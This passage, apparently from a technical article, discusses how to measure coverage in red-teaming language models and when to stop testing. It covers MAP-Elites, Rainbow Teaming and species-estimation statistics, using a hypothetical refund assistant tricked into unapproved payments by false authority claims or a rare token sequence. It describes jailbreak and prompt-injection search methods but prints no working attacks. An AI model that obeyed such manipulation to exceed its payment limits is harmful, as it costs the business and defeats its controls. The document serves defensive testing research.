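A neuron's "usual range" is the range of values it takes on the training data. NC did worst at low thresholds, often because coverage was already complete. At a threshold of 0.25, even the set of near-copies gave 100 percent coverage of BERT, so full coverage required very little variety. Most of the criteria also passed the variety check for translation and summarization.

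This could help a red-teamer notice when a search has narrowed. If an attacker model sent the refund assistant 3,000 versions of the regional-director claim, those messages should score lower than 3,000 messages with many different excuses. But the red-teamer could also compare embeddings of the messages, which requires no access to the assistant's weights. Neuron coverage is worth measuring for this purpose only if it reveals differences that the text doesn't.

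### Does neuron coverage improve the search?

Even a weak signal might help a fuzzer if it accumulates over many rounds. To test this, Ren and colleagues started with 1,000 inputs and generated 10,000 new ones by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. One version of the search mutated inputs at random. The others also kept inputs that increased coverage and mutated them further, much as AFL does.

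| Guidance for the search | Inputs that caused mistakes, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| NC | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

NC made almost no difference, and its 15 extra mistakes could easily be due to chance. Using all three criteria raised the share of inputs that caused mistakes from 15.89 to 20.45 percent, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The abstract also gives this figure, but the introduction puts the gain at 3.35 percent.

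Coverage guidance caused 29 percent more mistakes than random mutation from the same number of inputs, though Ren and colleagues call the improvement slight. Random mutation would need about 12,900 inputs to cause the same 2,045 mistakes, so guidance saves time only if measuring coverage adds less than 29 percent to the time each test takes. The study reports about 265 seconds for the search with all three criteria but no time for random mutation, so we can't tell which was more efficient. For translation and summarization, the search with all three criteria also reduced output quality more than random mutation did, but its time rose to about 7,700 seconds.

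These results may not carry over to red-teaming. Misclassifying an input is a different kind of failure from paying an unapproved refund. Ren and colleagues leave attacks such as prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model reads, to future work. They also averaged each neuron's values over all the tokens in the input, so a rare three-token sequence that affected a neuron at only a few positions in a long message might barely change the average.

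### Coverage of safety concepts

A newer approach measures only the internal activity that seems relevant to safety. *RACC* (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria, 2026) argues that the older neuron criteria don't scale to large language models and have different aims from safety testing. It instead uses patterns of internal activity that represent safety concepts. One group of its criteria measures how well the tests cover each concept, and the other measures how well they cover combinations of concepts. The number of combinations grows quickly as concepts are added, and 20 concepts have 190 possible pairs.

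*RACC* reports that in controlled tests, the new criteria distinguished effective jailbreak prompts from invalid or repetitive ones. They outperformed older criteria based on individual neurons. This is encouraging because the older criteria had barely distinguished inputs that caused mistakes from harmless variations.

But the score depends on which concepts the tester includes. Concepts about violence, crime and other common harms might not detect an unapproved refund, since paying a customer 150 dollars is harmless in most conversations. The shop would need a concept closer to its rule, such as acting without permission, and would need to check that the model represents it in a usable way. Even then, the rare token sequence might disable the rule without activating that concept.

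To see whether such a criterion guides a search well, the shop could run the same search with and without it, on the same budget, on its copies of the assistant with planted faults. To see whether it is useful for judging test sets, the shop would draw many sets of the same size, say 500 messages each, and check whether higher-scoring sets find more of the planted faults. The same experiments would work for criteria based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into a larger number of more specific features.

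## Measuring coverage by behaviours and rules

Neuron coverage requires the target's weights. A tester without them can list kinds of messages to try, or rules the target should follow, and count how many the tests have covered. This result is also easier to act on than neuron coverage. If no test of a shop's chatbot includes a refund request in Spanish, the tester knows to add one. But somebody has to write the list, and the coverage percentage depends on what it includes.

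### MAP-Elites: the best case of each kind

MAP-Elites, which found the most failing cells in the grid contest run by Munshi and colleagues, is the basis of most behavior grids in red-teaming. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe it with examples such as robot design. The user picks a few features, such as height and weight, and divides each into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell, and the table of cells is the archive. The search measures two things about every candidate: its descriptor, which is its position on the chosen features, and its performance, such as speed. It then follows five steps:

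1. Generate some random candidates and place each in its cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a slightly changed copy of its candidate.
3. Measure the copy's descriptor and performance.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a worse candidate, store the copy there. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Return to step 2.

A candidate competes only with others in the same cell, so the fastest heavy robot survives even if every light robot is faster. But each cell holds only one candidate, a limit that *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticizes for restricting diversity in red-teaming. If a claim of authority and the rare token sequence fell into the same cell of the refund assistant's archive, the archive would keep only the one with the higher score.

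Mouret and Clune define coverage as the number of filled cells divided by the number that could be filled. The second number is usually unknown, because a cell may be empty either because it is impossible to fill, as with a height and weight that physics rules out, or because the search missed it. Unlike a constraint solver, MAP-Elites can't prove which. Testers therefore often divide by the total number of cells instead, as *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) does.

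The same paper uses the QD-score (for "quality-diversity"), which adds up the performance of all stored candidates. Suppose an archive for the refund assistant has six cells, and the judge scores each reply from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as a failure. One search fills all six cells with replies that score 0.3. Another fills only two cells, with replies that score 0.9. Both have a QD-score of 1.8, although only the second search found any failures.

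### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites to prompts. Its main archive has a cell for each combination of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. In each round, the program picks a stored prompt and a destination cell, favoring cells where the current prompt works poorly. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new risk category and then the new style. If the result is different enough from the original, the program sends it to the target model. A judge model compares the target's reply with its reply to the destination cell's current prompt, and the prompt that produced the more harmful reply is stored in the cell.

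After 2,000 rounds, every cell held a prompt, and about 92 percent of these prompts produced unsafe replies from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, both now old. Visit coverage was therefore 100 percent and failure coverage about 92 percent. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that ignored the stored prompts and one that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both did worse, which suggests that an attack from one cell is often a good starting point for another.

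Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell first and relies on the rewriting model to produce a prompt that fits it, whereas MAP-Elites generates a candidate first and then measures which cell it belongs to. Choosing the cell first avoids classifier errors and stops the rewriting model from skipping whole categories, but a prompt stored under "role play" may contain no role play.

Different cells can also hold nearly identical prompts. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter for similar prompts, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 percent, but the archive filled with near-copies. Self-BLEU, a measure of how much wording the prompts share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A tester who looked only at failure coverage would have preferred the less varied archive.

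Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* by training several attacker models to produce prompts for chosen combinations of risk and style. They report a 26 percent higher QD-score and 28 percent higher coverage than earlier ways of training attackers.

Randomness in the assistant's replies can make any of these archives misleading. Suppose a search sends 20 false claims of authority in each of 50 cells, and every claim has a 1 in 200 chance of working. About five cells will record a payout and look like weak spots, although the assistant is equally weak in all 50. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) re-evaluates stored candidates and compares the original QD-score with a corrected one. The shop should likewise rerun stored prompts many times before concluding that one cell is weaker than another.

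### What the choice of axes hides

A coarse list is easy to complete. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six threat categories, including data theft and inappropriate tool use. A category counts as covered once any prompt scores above a threshold for it, so this is failure coverage. The search found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B and covered all six categories, but six vulnerabilities, one per category, could have been enough. Every unapproved refund would fall under inappropriate tool use, and the first one found would cover that category.

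Finer grids have the opposite problem, because some of their cells may be impossible to fill. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used a grid of 216 cells, combining six attack strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 cells, or 16.7 percent. It built its prompts from templates around a single placeholder request, so a given strategy and encoding may produce prompts in only one or two of the length ranges. The search could therefore have filled a much larger share of the cells that were possible to fill.

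*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) replaced length with the category of harm. Its grid has 288 cells and room for eight categories, but the test requests come from only seven, so 36 cells apparently can't be filled. The study tested four generations of Google's Gemma models, and the results show how much failure coverage depends on the judge's instructions. For Gemma 4, 34 percent of the stored prompts avoided a refusal, but only 12 percent produced a harmful reply. The first version of the paper had counted every non-refusal as a success. Separate runs could also produce very different maps. In the copyright category, the success rates against Gemma 4 were 3, 69 and 3 percent.

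When the target is an agent, a tester can also record which tools it used. *T-MAP* (2026) still builds its archive from eight risk categories and eight attack styles, but it separately counts the different sequences of tool calls that completed a harmful action. This count is useful because, as the paper argues, an attacker could fill most of the archive by presenting the same sequence of actions in different styles. In tests on agents using five sets of tools, including Gmail and Slack, *T-MAP*'s search completed harmful actions in an average of 58 percent of the archive's cells and found an average of 22 different successful sequences. A search modelled on Rainbow Teaming averaged 33 percent and 13 sequences.

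For the refund assistant, five excuses that each lead to one payment of 150 dollars would fill five cells but add only one sequence. Two payments of 75 dollars would add another. However, the broad fault and the rare token sequence can both lead to a single payment of 150 dollars, so counting sequences would not distinguish them.

A tester can avoid fixed categories by grouping similar prompts during the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compares two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and one based on a model that predicts whether one text implies another. It combines each measure with two grouping rules, one that compares prompts with a group's best member and one that links prompts through chains of neighbors.

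On the same 3,139 prompts, the four combinations produced between 10 and 463 groups. With the chain rule, 1.7 percent of group members were off topic when embeddings were used, compared with 80.6 percent when implication was used, because implication put prompts on unrelated topics in the same chain. In live searches, the implication-based version typically ended with only two groups but tied for the highest typical score. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of groups doesn't establish diversity. The groups also can't be used to calculate a coverage percentage, because their total number isn't known in advance.

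| Work | What defines a group or cell | Total | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Threat category | 6 | All failing |
| *T-MAP* | Risk and attack style | 64 | About 37 failing per setting |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Risk and attack style | 100 | About 92 failing |
| Mitra, first study | Strategy, encoding and length | 216 | 36 filled |
| Mitra, second study | Strategy, encoding and harm | 288 | 12 to 34 percent of stored prompts harmful, depending on the model |
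| Shelar and Desell | Similarity to other prompts | Not fixed | Typically 2 to 89 groups in live searches |

These results can't be used to rank the searches, because their cells mean different things. *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) compares methods by placing all their results on one predefined grid. A team choosing between two attacker models should also put both models' results on one grid, and use the same judge for both.

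### Visited, failing and certified cells

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) distinguishes three ways a cell can be covered. The attacks target models that score each step of a mathematical solution. An attack succeeds if it changes a correct solution into a wrong one and raises its score. The severity of a cell is the largest rise in score that any successful attack in the cell could cause, on a scale from 0 to 1.

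| Cell | What the tester must show | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Visited | At least one valid test in the cell | One message in Spanish that claims authority |
| Failing | At least one confirmed failure in the cell | One such message that produced an unapproved payment |
| Certified | No possible test in the cell exceeds a stated severity | Proof that the payment tool blocks every unapproved payment above 100 dollars |

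High visit coverage with low failure coverage can mean that the model is safe or that the search was weak. In *Manifold of Failure*, the safest model had the highest visit coverage.

A cell can still be vulnerable after its stored attack stops working, so that attack's failure doesn't show that the cell is repaired. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 1,200 prompts from their archives, and its failure rate on 300 unseen prompts from other archives fell from 92 to 0.3 percent. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the newly trained model, the new search reached a success rate of 39 percent.

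Even a new search that finds nothing doesn't certify a cell, because a stronger attack may exist. Certifying a cell requires an argument that covers every possible input. Such an argument is rarely available for a language model, but the payment tool is ordinary software, so symbolic execution might prove that its code never pays more than 100 dollars without an approval on file, whatever the assistant requests. This would certify every cell against such payments, but not against false promises of a refund.

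### Why a covered fraction can't bound the worst cell

Suppose a tester has found and repaired the faults in 96 percent of the cells. It is tempting to conclude that the worst remaining fault can be only 4 percent as severe as the original worst one. Shihab and Afrin prove that no rule of this kind can hold in general. The argument takes five steps:

1. Suppose the tester covers any share of the cells below 100 percent, and the repairs reduce the severity of every covered cell to zero. No repair could do better.
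2. At least one cell is still uncovered.
3. The share counts cells and contains no information about how severe they are. It would be the same if the uncovered cell were the worst in the whole grid.
4. In that case, the worst severity is exactly what it was before the repairs.
5. Any formula that promised a lower worst severity from the share alone would be wrong in this case, so no such formula holds for every target.

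With 1,000 cells, a tester could repair 999 perfectly and still leave the worst fault untouched.

Certified coverage can limit the average severity. If a share ρ of the cells has a certified severity of at most ε, then

average severity ≤ ρ · ε + (1 − ρ) · (*U* + ζ).

Here *U* is the highest severity in the other cells before the repair, and ζ is the largest increase that the repair caused in any of them. For ρ = 0.96, ε = 0.02, *U* = 1 and ζ = 0, the average is at most about 0.06. Coverage also guarantees that at most 4 percent of the cells have a severity above 0.02. But the average gives every cell equal weight, and an attacker who finds the worst cell can use it every time.

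Shihab and Afrin illustrated the problem on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a simulated repair reduced the severity of every cell it reached to 0.0167.

| Evaluations | Cells covered | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

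As coverage rose from 55 to 82 percent, the search repaired more than 150 cells without changing the worst severity. At 96 percent, it had still missed a cell with a severity of 0.62. The test used no language model, and real repairs are rarely so clean, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't estimate how severe missed faults would be in a real system.

Further training only partly repaired a real scoring model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The number of problems on which attacks succeeded fell from 8 of 54 to between two and four. But the largest score increase from an attack shrank only from 0.33 to between 0.18 and 0.21, so more than half of the worst severity remained. Training on attacks from random or exhaustive search worked at least as well as training on those from MAP-Elites. Random and exhaustive search also found more failing cells on a 25-cell grid, 48 percent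 against 40, so testers should try every cell when a grid is small enough.

### A bound based on distance

To bound the worst case, the tester needs to know how far every possible attack is from one that has been tested. Shihab and Afrin prove that

worst severity ≤ ε + *L* · *r*.

The audit residual ε is the highest severity among the audited examples after the repair. The covering radius *r* is the greatest distance from any possible attack to its nearest audited example. The Lipschitz constant *L* limits how much severity can change per unit of distance. Every attack lies within *r* of an audited example whose severity is at most ε, and moving from that example to the attack can add at most *L* times *r*, so no attack can have a severity above ε + *Lr*. If ε is 0.02, *L* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, this limit is 0.12.

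For the real scoring model, Shihab and Afrin put rough values into this formula, with *L* = 0.46 and a residual of 0.02. The result was 0.48 when they audited 5 to 20 of the 25 cells, because some cell was always a full unit away from the audited ones. That is higher than the 0.29 for the worst attack the search had found before any repair. The result fell to 0.02 only when they audited all 25. They call these values diagnostics rather than certificates, because the distance between cells ignores differences between attacks in the same cell.

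All three terms are hard to know for language. The refund assistant's narrow fault shows the problem with *L*. If adding the rare token sequence moves a message by a distance of 0.05 and raises the chance of a payout from zero to one, *L* is at least 20. Even with a residual of zero, keeping the bound at 0.1 would then require an audited message within 0.005 of every possible message. A tester who hasn't found the sequence will also underestimate *L*, because the largest rate of change seen in tests is only a lower limit.

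The covering radius depends on messages nobody has thought of, including strings of gibberish. The tester also has to choose a distance that reflects how the assistant behaves, because two texts with similar embeddings can have very different effects. The residual is the easiest term to measure, but each audited message needs hundreds of runs because the assistant's replies vary randomly.

### Using rules as the list

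A tester can take the list of rules to cover from a published specification rather than invent one. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to behave. The tester can divide such a document into clauses and count how many have at least one suitable test and a judge that can detect a violation.

A coverage percentage depends on the total used. LEST tested nine claims from system cards, which is 31 percent of the claims its researchers considered testable but only 16 percent of all the real claims. The list of rules can also change. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values and removed much of its detailed guidance on style, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Coverage of the old clauses isn't comparable with coverage of the new text, so a report should name the version it used.

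One test per clause is a low standard, much like statement coverage. The shop's rule about refunds above 100 dollars raises several questions, such as who counts as a manager and whether two payments on one order count together. A single polite request for a 150-dollar refund would cover the clause without testing any of them.

Clauses can also conflict. If the refund policy tells the assistant to compensate customers fully for late deliveries, a late order worth 150 dollars sets that clause against the approval limit. A policy with 12 clauses has 66 pairs, although many will never conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) applied this idea to 12 general-purpose models, using generated scenarios that forced a choice between two legitimate values. The models' responses differed substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios, which helped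 the researchers find contradictions and unclear wording in the specifications. When two clauses contradict each other, the tester may need to report a fault in the rules, since no reply could satisfy both.

Rules describe what a model must not do, but rarely what might cause it to do so. A rare token sequence and a claim of authority could lead a model to violate the same clause, so a test suite that covers every clause could easily miss the token sequence.

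### A pairwise grid for the refund assistant

To look for causes, the shop can list conditions that might affect the assistant and combine them. A grid of every combination quickly becomes too large. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) points out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Six features with ten values each give a million cells.

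Combinatorial testing, a standard method for ordinary software, reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in some test. The reasoning is that many faults depend on just one or two conditions. Suppose the shop chooses four conditions with three values each. The full grid has 81 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | Excuse | Request | Timing | Language |
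|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 101 dollars | First message | English |
| 2 | None | 150 dollars | After a refusal | French |
| 3 | None | 75 dollars twice | After three cancelled orders | Spanish |
| 4 | Regional director | 101 dollars | After a refusal | Spanish |
| 5 | Regional director | 150 dollars | After three cancelled orders | English |
| 6 | Regional director | 75 dollars twice | First message | French |
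| 7 | Approval by telephone | 101 dollars | After three cancelled orders | French |
| 8 | Approval by telephone | 150 dollars | First message | Spanish |
| 9 | Approval by telephone | 75 dollars twice | After a refusal | English |

The four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has nine possible combinations of values, which makes 54 combinations. Each test covers six of them, and the nine tests together cover every combination exactly once. The tests include requests made after three cancelled orders, which a search from outside could easily miss.

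The nine tests cover only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. They will miss a fault that occurs only when a supposed regional director asks for 150 dollars in Spanish. They will also miss the rare token sequence, because it isn't on the list.

Randomness in the model's replies is a bigger problem. Six of the nine tests include a false claim of authority. If each of those six has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a payout, running all nine tests once gives 100 percent pairwise coverage but only a 3 percent chance of finding the broad fault. Running each test 600 times gives each of the six a 95 percent chance of producing at least one payout. That takes 5,400 attempts, slightly less than the first stage of the shop's search budget. A useful coverage report should therefore state how many times the tester ran each test.

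### A proposal for a useful coverage measure

These results suggest four criteria for behavior coverage. They are a proposal, not an established standard.

1. **Fix the list before the search.** A tester who adds or merges cells afterwards can raise the percentage without running another test. New kinds of failure should go into a separate list, and into the grid for the next campaign.
2. **Choose cells whose members behave alike.** One test says little about the rest of a cell if the messages in it have very different failure rates. A cell for "requests for 150 dollars" would combine polite requests with false claims of authority. The shop can check this by running several new messages from the same cell many times each, and splitting the cell if their failure rates clearly differ.
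3. **Report visits and failures separately.** The report should give the number of visited cells, the number of failing cells and the number of attempts in each. It should call a cell certified only if there is a proof.
4. **Weight cells by severity and use.** A cell that could cost the shop thousands of dollars should count for more than one that could cost ten. The shop should also publish the unweighted figure, so that readers can see the effect of the weights.

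If *w*ᵢ is the weight of cell *i*, the weighted visit coverage is

Σ *w*ᵢ (over visited cells) / Σ *w*ᵢ (over all cells).

The weight for use should reflect how easily someone could find and repeat an attack, as well as ordinary use, because dishonest customers choose the messages that work. If 98 percent of customers make honest requests, tests weighted by ordinary use alone could reach 98 percent coverage without including a single false claim of authority.

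### Does coverage predict later failures?

A measure could meet all four criteria and still be only weakly related to undiscovered faults. The shop can check this by comparing test suites of equal size, as Inozemtseva and Holmes did for ordinary software.

The shop would first build 40 test suites of 500 messages each, with different levels of coverage. It would run them all on the same version of the assistant, with the same judge, and record the failure classes each suite exposed. A separate team would then search that version for failures with a different method, without seeing the grid or the results. For each suite, the shop would calculate the share of the team's failure classes that the suite had also exposed. If the measure is useful, suites with higher coverage should have exposed a larger share.

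The second search must not use the grid, because a search that tries to fill cells will tend to find the failures that the grid describes. It must also find enough classes to distinguish the suites, since with only two, every suite would score 0, 50 or 100 percent. With 40 suites, a correlation below about 0.3 could easily be due to chance. The shop should also check whether the grid predicts better than a simpler measure, such as the variety of the messages' embeddings.

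Higher coverage might predict finding fewer failures. With 500 messages, a suite that covers 50 cells can send only ten to each, while a suite that covers five can send 100 to each. If only one cell contains a fault, and the fault appears once in 200 attempts, ten messages in that cell have a 5 percent chance of exposing it and 100 messages have a 39 percent chance. The first suite is more likely to cover the faulty cell, but the second is more likely to expose the fault if it covers that cell. The experiment should therefore use the number of messages the shop can send in a real campaign, because the best balance between breadth and repetition depends on that number.

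## Deciding when to stop, and what a run without new failures shows

A full grid isn't enough reason to stop testing, because there may be failures that none of its cells describe. In practice, testers often rely on experience to decide when to stop. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) recalls a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify the security of medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk could remain, so each security researcher chose when to stop.

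Böhme proposes estimating how often further tests will reveal something new, which doesn't require similar inputs to behave alike. This addresses a good reason to doubt that statistics could do better, which is that software can behave very differently on similar inputs. The pricing program runs normally on coupon 90206 and crashes on 90207. Engineers testing a bridge, by contrast, can try a few loads and infer how it will behave under the loads in between, because small changes in load have small effects.

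### Failure classes as species

Ecologists can't count every species in a forest either. One survey of less than half a hectare of rainforest took 66 person-years and collected 129,494 insects and other arthropods from 6,144 species. Ecologists use samples like this to estimate how many species they have missed.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies ecologists' methods for estimating undiscovered species to software testing. Each test corresponds to a captured animal, and each kind of program behavior to a species. In red-teaming, the species are failure classes, and all the tests that cause no failure form one very common class. The methods rest on the hypothesis that the rarest classes found so far are a guide to those still missing. If many classes have turned up only once, the search has probably missed others.

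The discovery probability is the chance that the next test reveals a new class. Suppose a tester runs *n* + 1 independent tests. The last test reveals a new class only if no earlier test belonged to that class, so its class must appear exactly once among all *n* + 1 tests. Since the tests are independent and come from the same source, the last one is no more likely than any other to be the sole member of its class. If *f*₁ classes appear exactly once, the chance that the last test belongs to one of them is therefore *f*₁ / (*n* + 1). The tester has run only *n* tests so far, so the Good-Turing estimate uses the count from those:

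discovery probability ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

Lee and Böhme (2024) note in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the average error from this substitution is at most 2 / (*n* + 1). They also developed a program that searches for a better formula for each sample. The formulas it found usually had a mean squared error about 20 percent lower than Good-Turing's.

A second formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates how many classes the tests have missed. If *f*₂ is the number of classes seen exactly twice, then

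unseen classes ≈ *f*₁² / (2 *f*₂).

To see why, suppose there are *K* rare classes and each appears λ times on average. About *K*e^(−λ) of them will not appear, *K*λe^(−λ) will appear once and *K*λ²e^(−λ)/2 will appear twice. Substituting the last two numbers into Chao's formula gives *K*e^(−λ), the number that did not appear. If some classes are rarer than others, the formula tends to underestimate the number of unseen classes, so testers should treat the result as a minimum.

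### Forty classes in 10,000 tests

Suppose a campaign against a chatbot runs 10,000 independent tests and finds 40 failure classes, of which 12 appear once and five appear twice. The discovery probability is 12 / 10,000, or 0.12 percent, and Chao's formula gives 144 / 10, or about 14 unseen classes. The campaign has therefore found at most about three quarters of the classes that its tests could reveal.

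Böhme also gives a formula for what *m* more tests would find. If *S* is the number of classes found so far and *f*₀ is the estimated number unseen, the expected total is

*S* + *f*₀ · [1 − (1 − *f*₁ / (*n* *f*₀ + *f*₁))ᵐ].

| Total tests | Expected classes found | Discovery probability | Average wait for a new class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.12% | 830 tests |
| 20,000 | 48 | 0.05% | 1,900 tests |
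| 40,000 | 53 | 0.01% | 10,000 tests |

These estimates are rough because only 12 classes were seen once. A 95 percent range for the current discovery probability is about 0.03 to 0.21 percent.

Estimates of the discovery probability are usually more trustworthy than estimates of the number of unseen classes. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives an example in which 15 replies from a language model have six distinct meanings, three of which appear once and two twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next reply has a new meaning is 20 percent, close to the true 21 percent. But Chao's formula gives about two unseen meanings, when the example has 21, each with a 1 percent chance of appearing.

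Some unseen classes are so rare that they barely affect either number. A random search has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of hitting the refund assistant's rare token sequence. Even a thousand such sequences would add almost nothing to the discovery probability, but an attacker would need to know only one of them.

### When the search learns from its finds

The derivation of Good-Turing assumes that every test comes from the same source and doesn't depend on earlier results. Fuzzers and attacker models break this assumption by design. Suppose an attacker model follows each new success with a small variation that also works. Every class will then appear at least twice, so *f*₁ and the estimated discovery probability will both be zero, even if the attacker model is still finding new classes at a steady rate.

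Fuzzers have a related problem. As a fuzzer collects better seeds, its chance of finding a particular error rises, so an estimate that weights early and late tests equally tends to understate the remaining risk. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and introduces two classes of estimators to correct for it.

The ordinary estimates can still be useful despite this bias. In the *STADS* study, Böhme ran AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found that the bias was reasonably low and shrank as the campaigns grew longer. But this is weak support for using the same formulas on an attacker model with memory, because such a model can change its whole approach after one success.

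Red-teamers can avoid much of the problem by treating a whole campaign as one observation. Suppose the tester runs 20 campaigns of 500 tests, each with no memory of the others, and 12 of the 40 classes turn up in only one campaign. By the same argument as before, the next campaign should find about 12 / 20, or 0.6, new classes. The prompts within a campaign can depend on one another to any degree. *STADS* includes a model for this kind of data, in which one observation can belong to several species.

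Rules that stop a search after a quiet period have a different weakness, which is that a long search can contain a quiet period by chance. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer finds fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. The refund assistant's budget has a similar rule, which ends a stage after 3,000 attempts with nothing new. Even if new classes turn up once in 1,000 attempts on average, a search of 12,800 attempts has a nearly 50 percent chance of containing such a stretch. The rule is a reasonable way to decide when to try another method, but meeting it doesn't show with 95 percent confidence that new classes are rarer than one in 1,000 attempts.

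### When the grouping rule decides the answer

Both formulas count classes, so their results depend on which failures the tester treats as the same. The 300 failing prompts in the refund campaign came from 150 templates, each filled with two order numbers. If every distinct text is a class, there are 300 classes and each appears once, so Good-Turing gives a 100 percent chance that the next failing prompt belongs to a new class. If the tester ignores order numbers, there are 150 classes and each appears twice, so the estimate drops to zero. Neither estimate is useful, partly because the prompts were generated in pairs and so were not independent.

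*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, October 2026) found the same sensitivity in real data. The researchers wanted to know how many distinct instructions could improve a prompt for a given task. For each of five benchmarks, they collected 180 candidate instructions from a language model in three separate runs. They grouped the instructions by word overlap, which is the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined.

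Whether the search appeared nearly finished or endless depended on the overlap threshold. At 50 percent, nearly every instruction formed its own group, and the estimated chance of finding a new one stayed near 100 percent. At 25 percent, the same data gave totals of about 191 instructions for the most limited benchmark and 550 for the most open one.

The estimate also depended on which model proposed the instructions. For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 instructions with a small model and 1,061 with a much stronger one. Leaving out one of the small model's runs at a time moved its estimate between 159 and 498. These totals count instructions, not failures, but a red-teamer who changes the attacker model should expect similar changes in the estimate. An estimate describes what a particular search could still find, and a different search may find much more.

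False alarms can also distort the estimates, because a judge's mistakes often have little in common, so each forms its own class. If eight of the chatbot's 12 classes seen once were false alarms, the discovery probability would fall from 0.12 to 0.04 percent, and the estimated number of unseen classes from 14 to about two. Testers should therefore manually check the classes seen once before using either formula. There are usually few of them, and they affect the estimates more than all the common classes combined.

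### What two searches have in common

A tester who runs two different searches can estimate the total number of faults from how many both found. Ecologists call this capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. If the two searches are independent, the second should find the same share of the first search's faults as of all faults. With *A* faults from the first search, *B* from the second and *M* found by both, the estimated total is

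*N* = *A* · *B* / *M*.

In Groß's comparison, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 confirmed vulnerabilities and the AI agent BigSleep found 45, but the overlap is uncertain. It was about 25 percent in production and 60 percent in separate experiments. Applying these percentages to the 37 and 45 vulnerabilities gives very different totals, depending on which percentage is used and whether it is a share of Fuzzilli's finds or of everything the two tools found.

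| Overlap assumed | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of Fuzzilli's finds | 9 | 73 | 185 | 112 |
| 25% of all finds | 16 | 66 | 104 | 38 |
| 60% of Fuzzilli's finds | 22 | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| 60% of all finds | 31 | 51 | 54 | 3 |

The number still unknown ranges from three to 112. The production overlap is probably too low, as Groß notes, which makes the estimated total too high. To use the method properly, a team should run both tools on the same frozen version of the software and group their finds by the same rule.

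Even then, the tools may not be independent. Both will probably find the easy bugs, which raises the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Suppose a program has 20 easy bugs, each with a 90 percent chance of turning up in either search, and 80 hard bugs, each with a 10 percent chance. Each search finds 26 bugs on average, and 17 of those turn up in both. The formula gives 26 × 26 / 17, or about 40 bugs in total. Together the searches have found 35 different bugs, so the work looks almost finished, although 65 bugs remain.

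Searches that look in different places cause the opposite error. An outside search of the refund assistant might find only prompts that claim authority, while a gradient search might find only strings of gibberish. If the two searches have no failures in common, the formula divides by zero and the shop can't estimate how many faults remain, though it does learn that it needs both searches.

### What the next failure costs

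Running more tests at once is a poor way to find additional bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* that a team with twice as many machines can find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding linearly more bugs in a fixed time requires exponentially more machines. For example, each additional bug found in 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines.

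Suppose, for example, that one failure class occurs once in 100 tests, the next once in 200, the next once in 400, with each class half as common as the last. Doubling the number of tests then reveals roughly one more class, so a tester who had run 10,000 tests would need about 10 million to find ten more. The extrapolation for the chatbot instead predicted 13 more classes from only 30,000 extra tests, because it assumed that only 14 remained. The further a tester extrapolates, the more the result depends on the assumed number of remaining classes.

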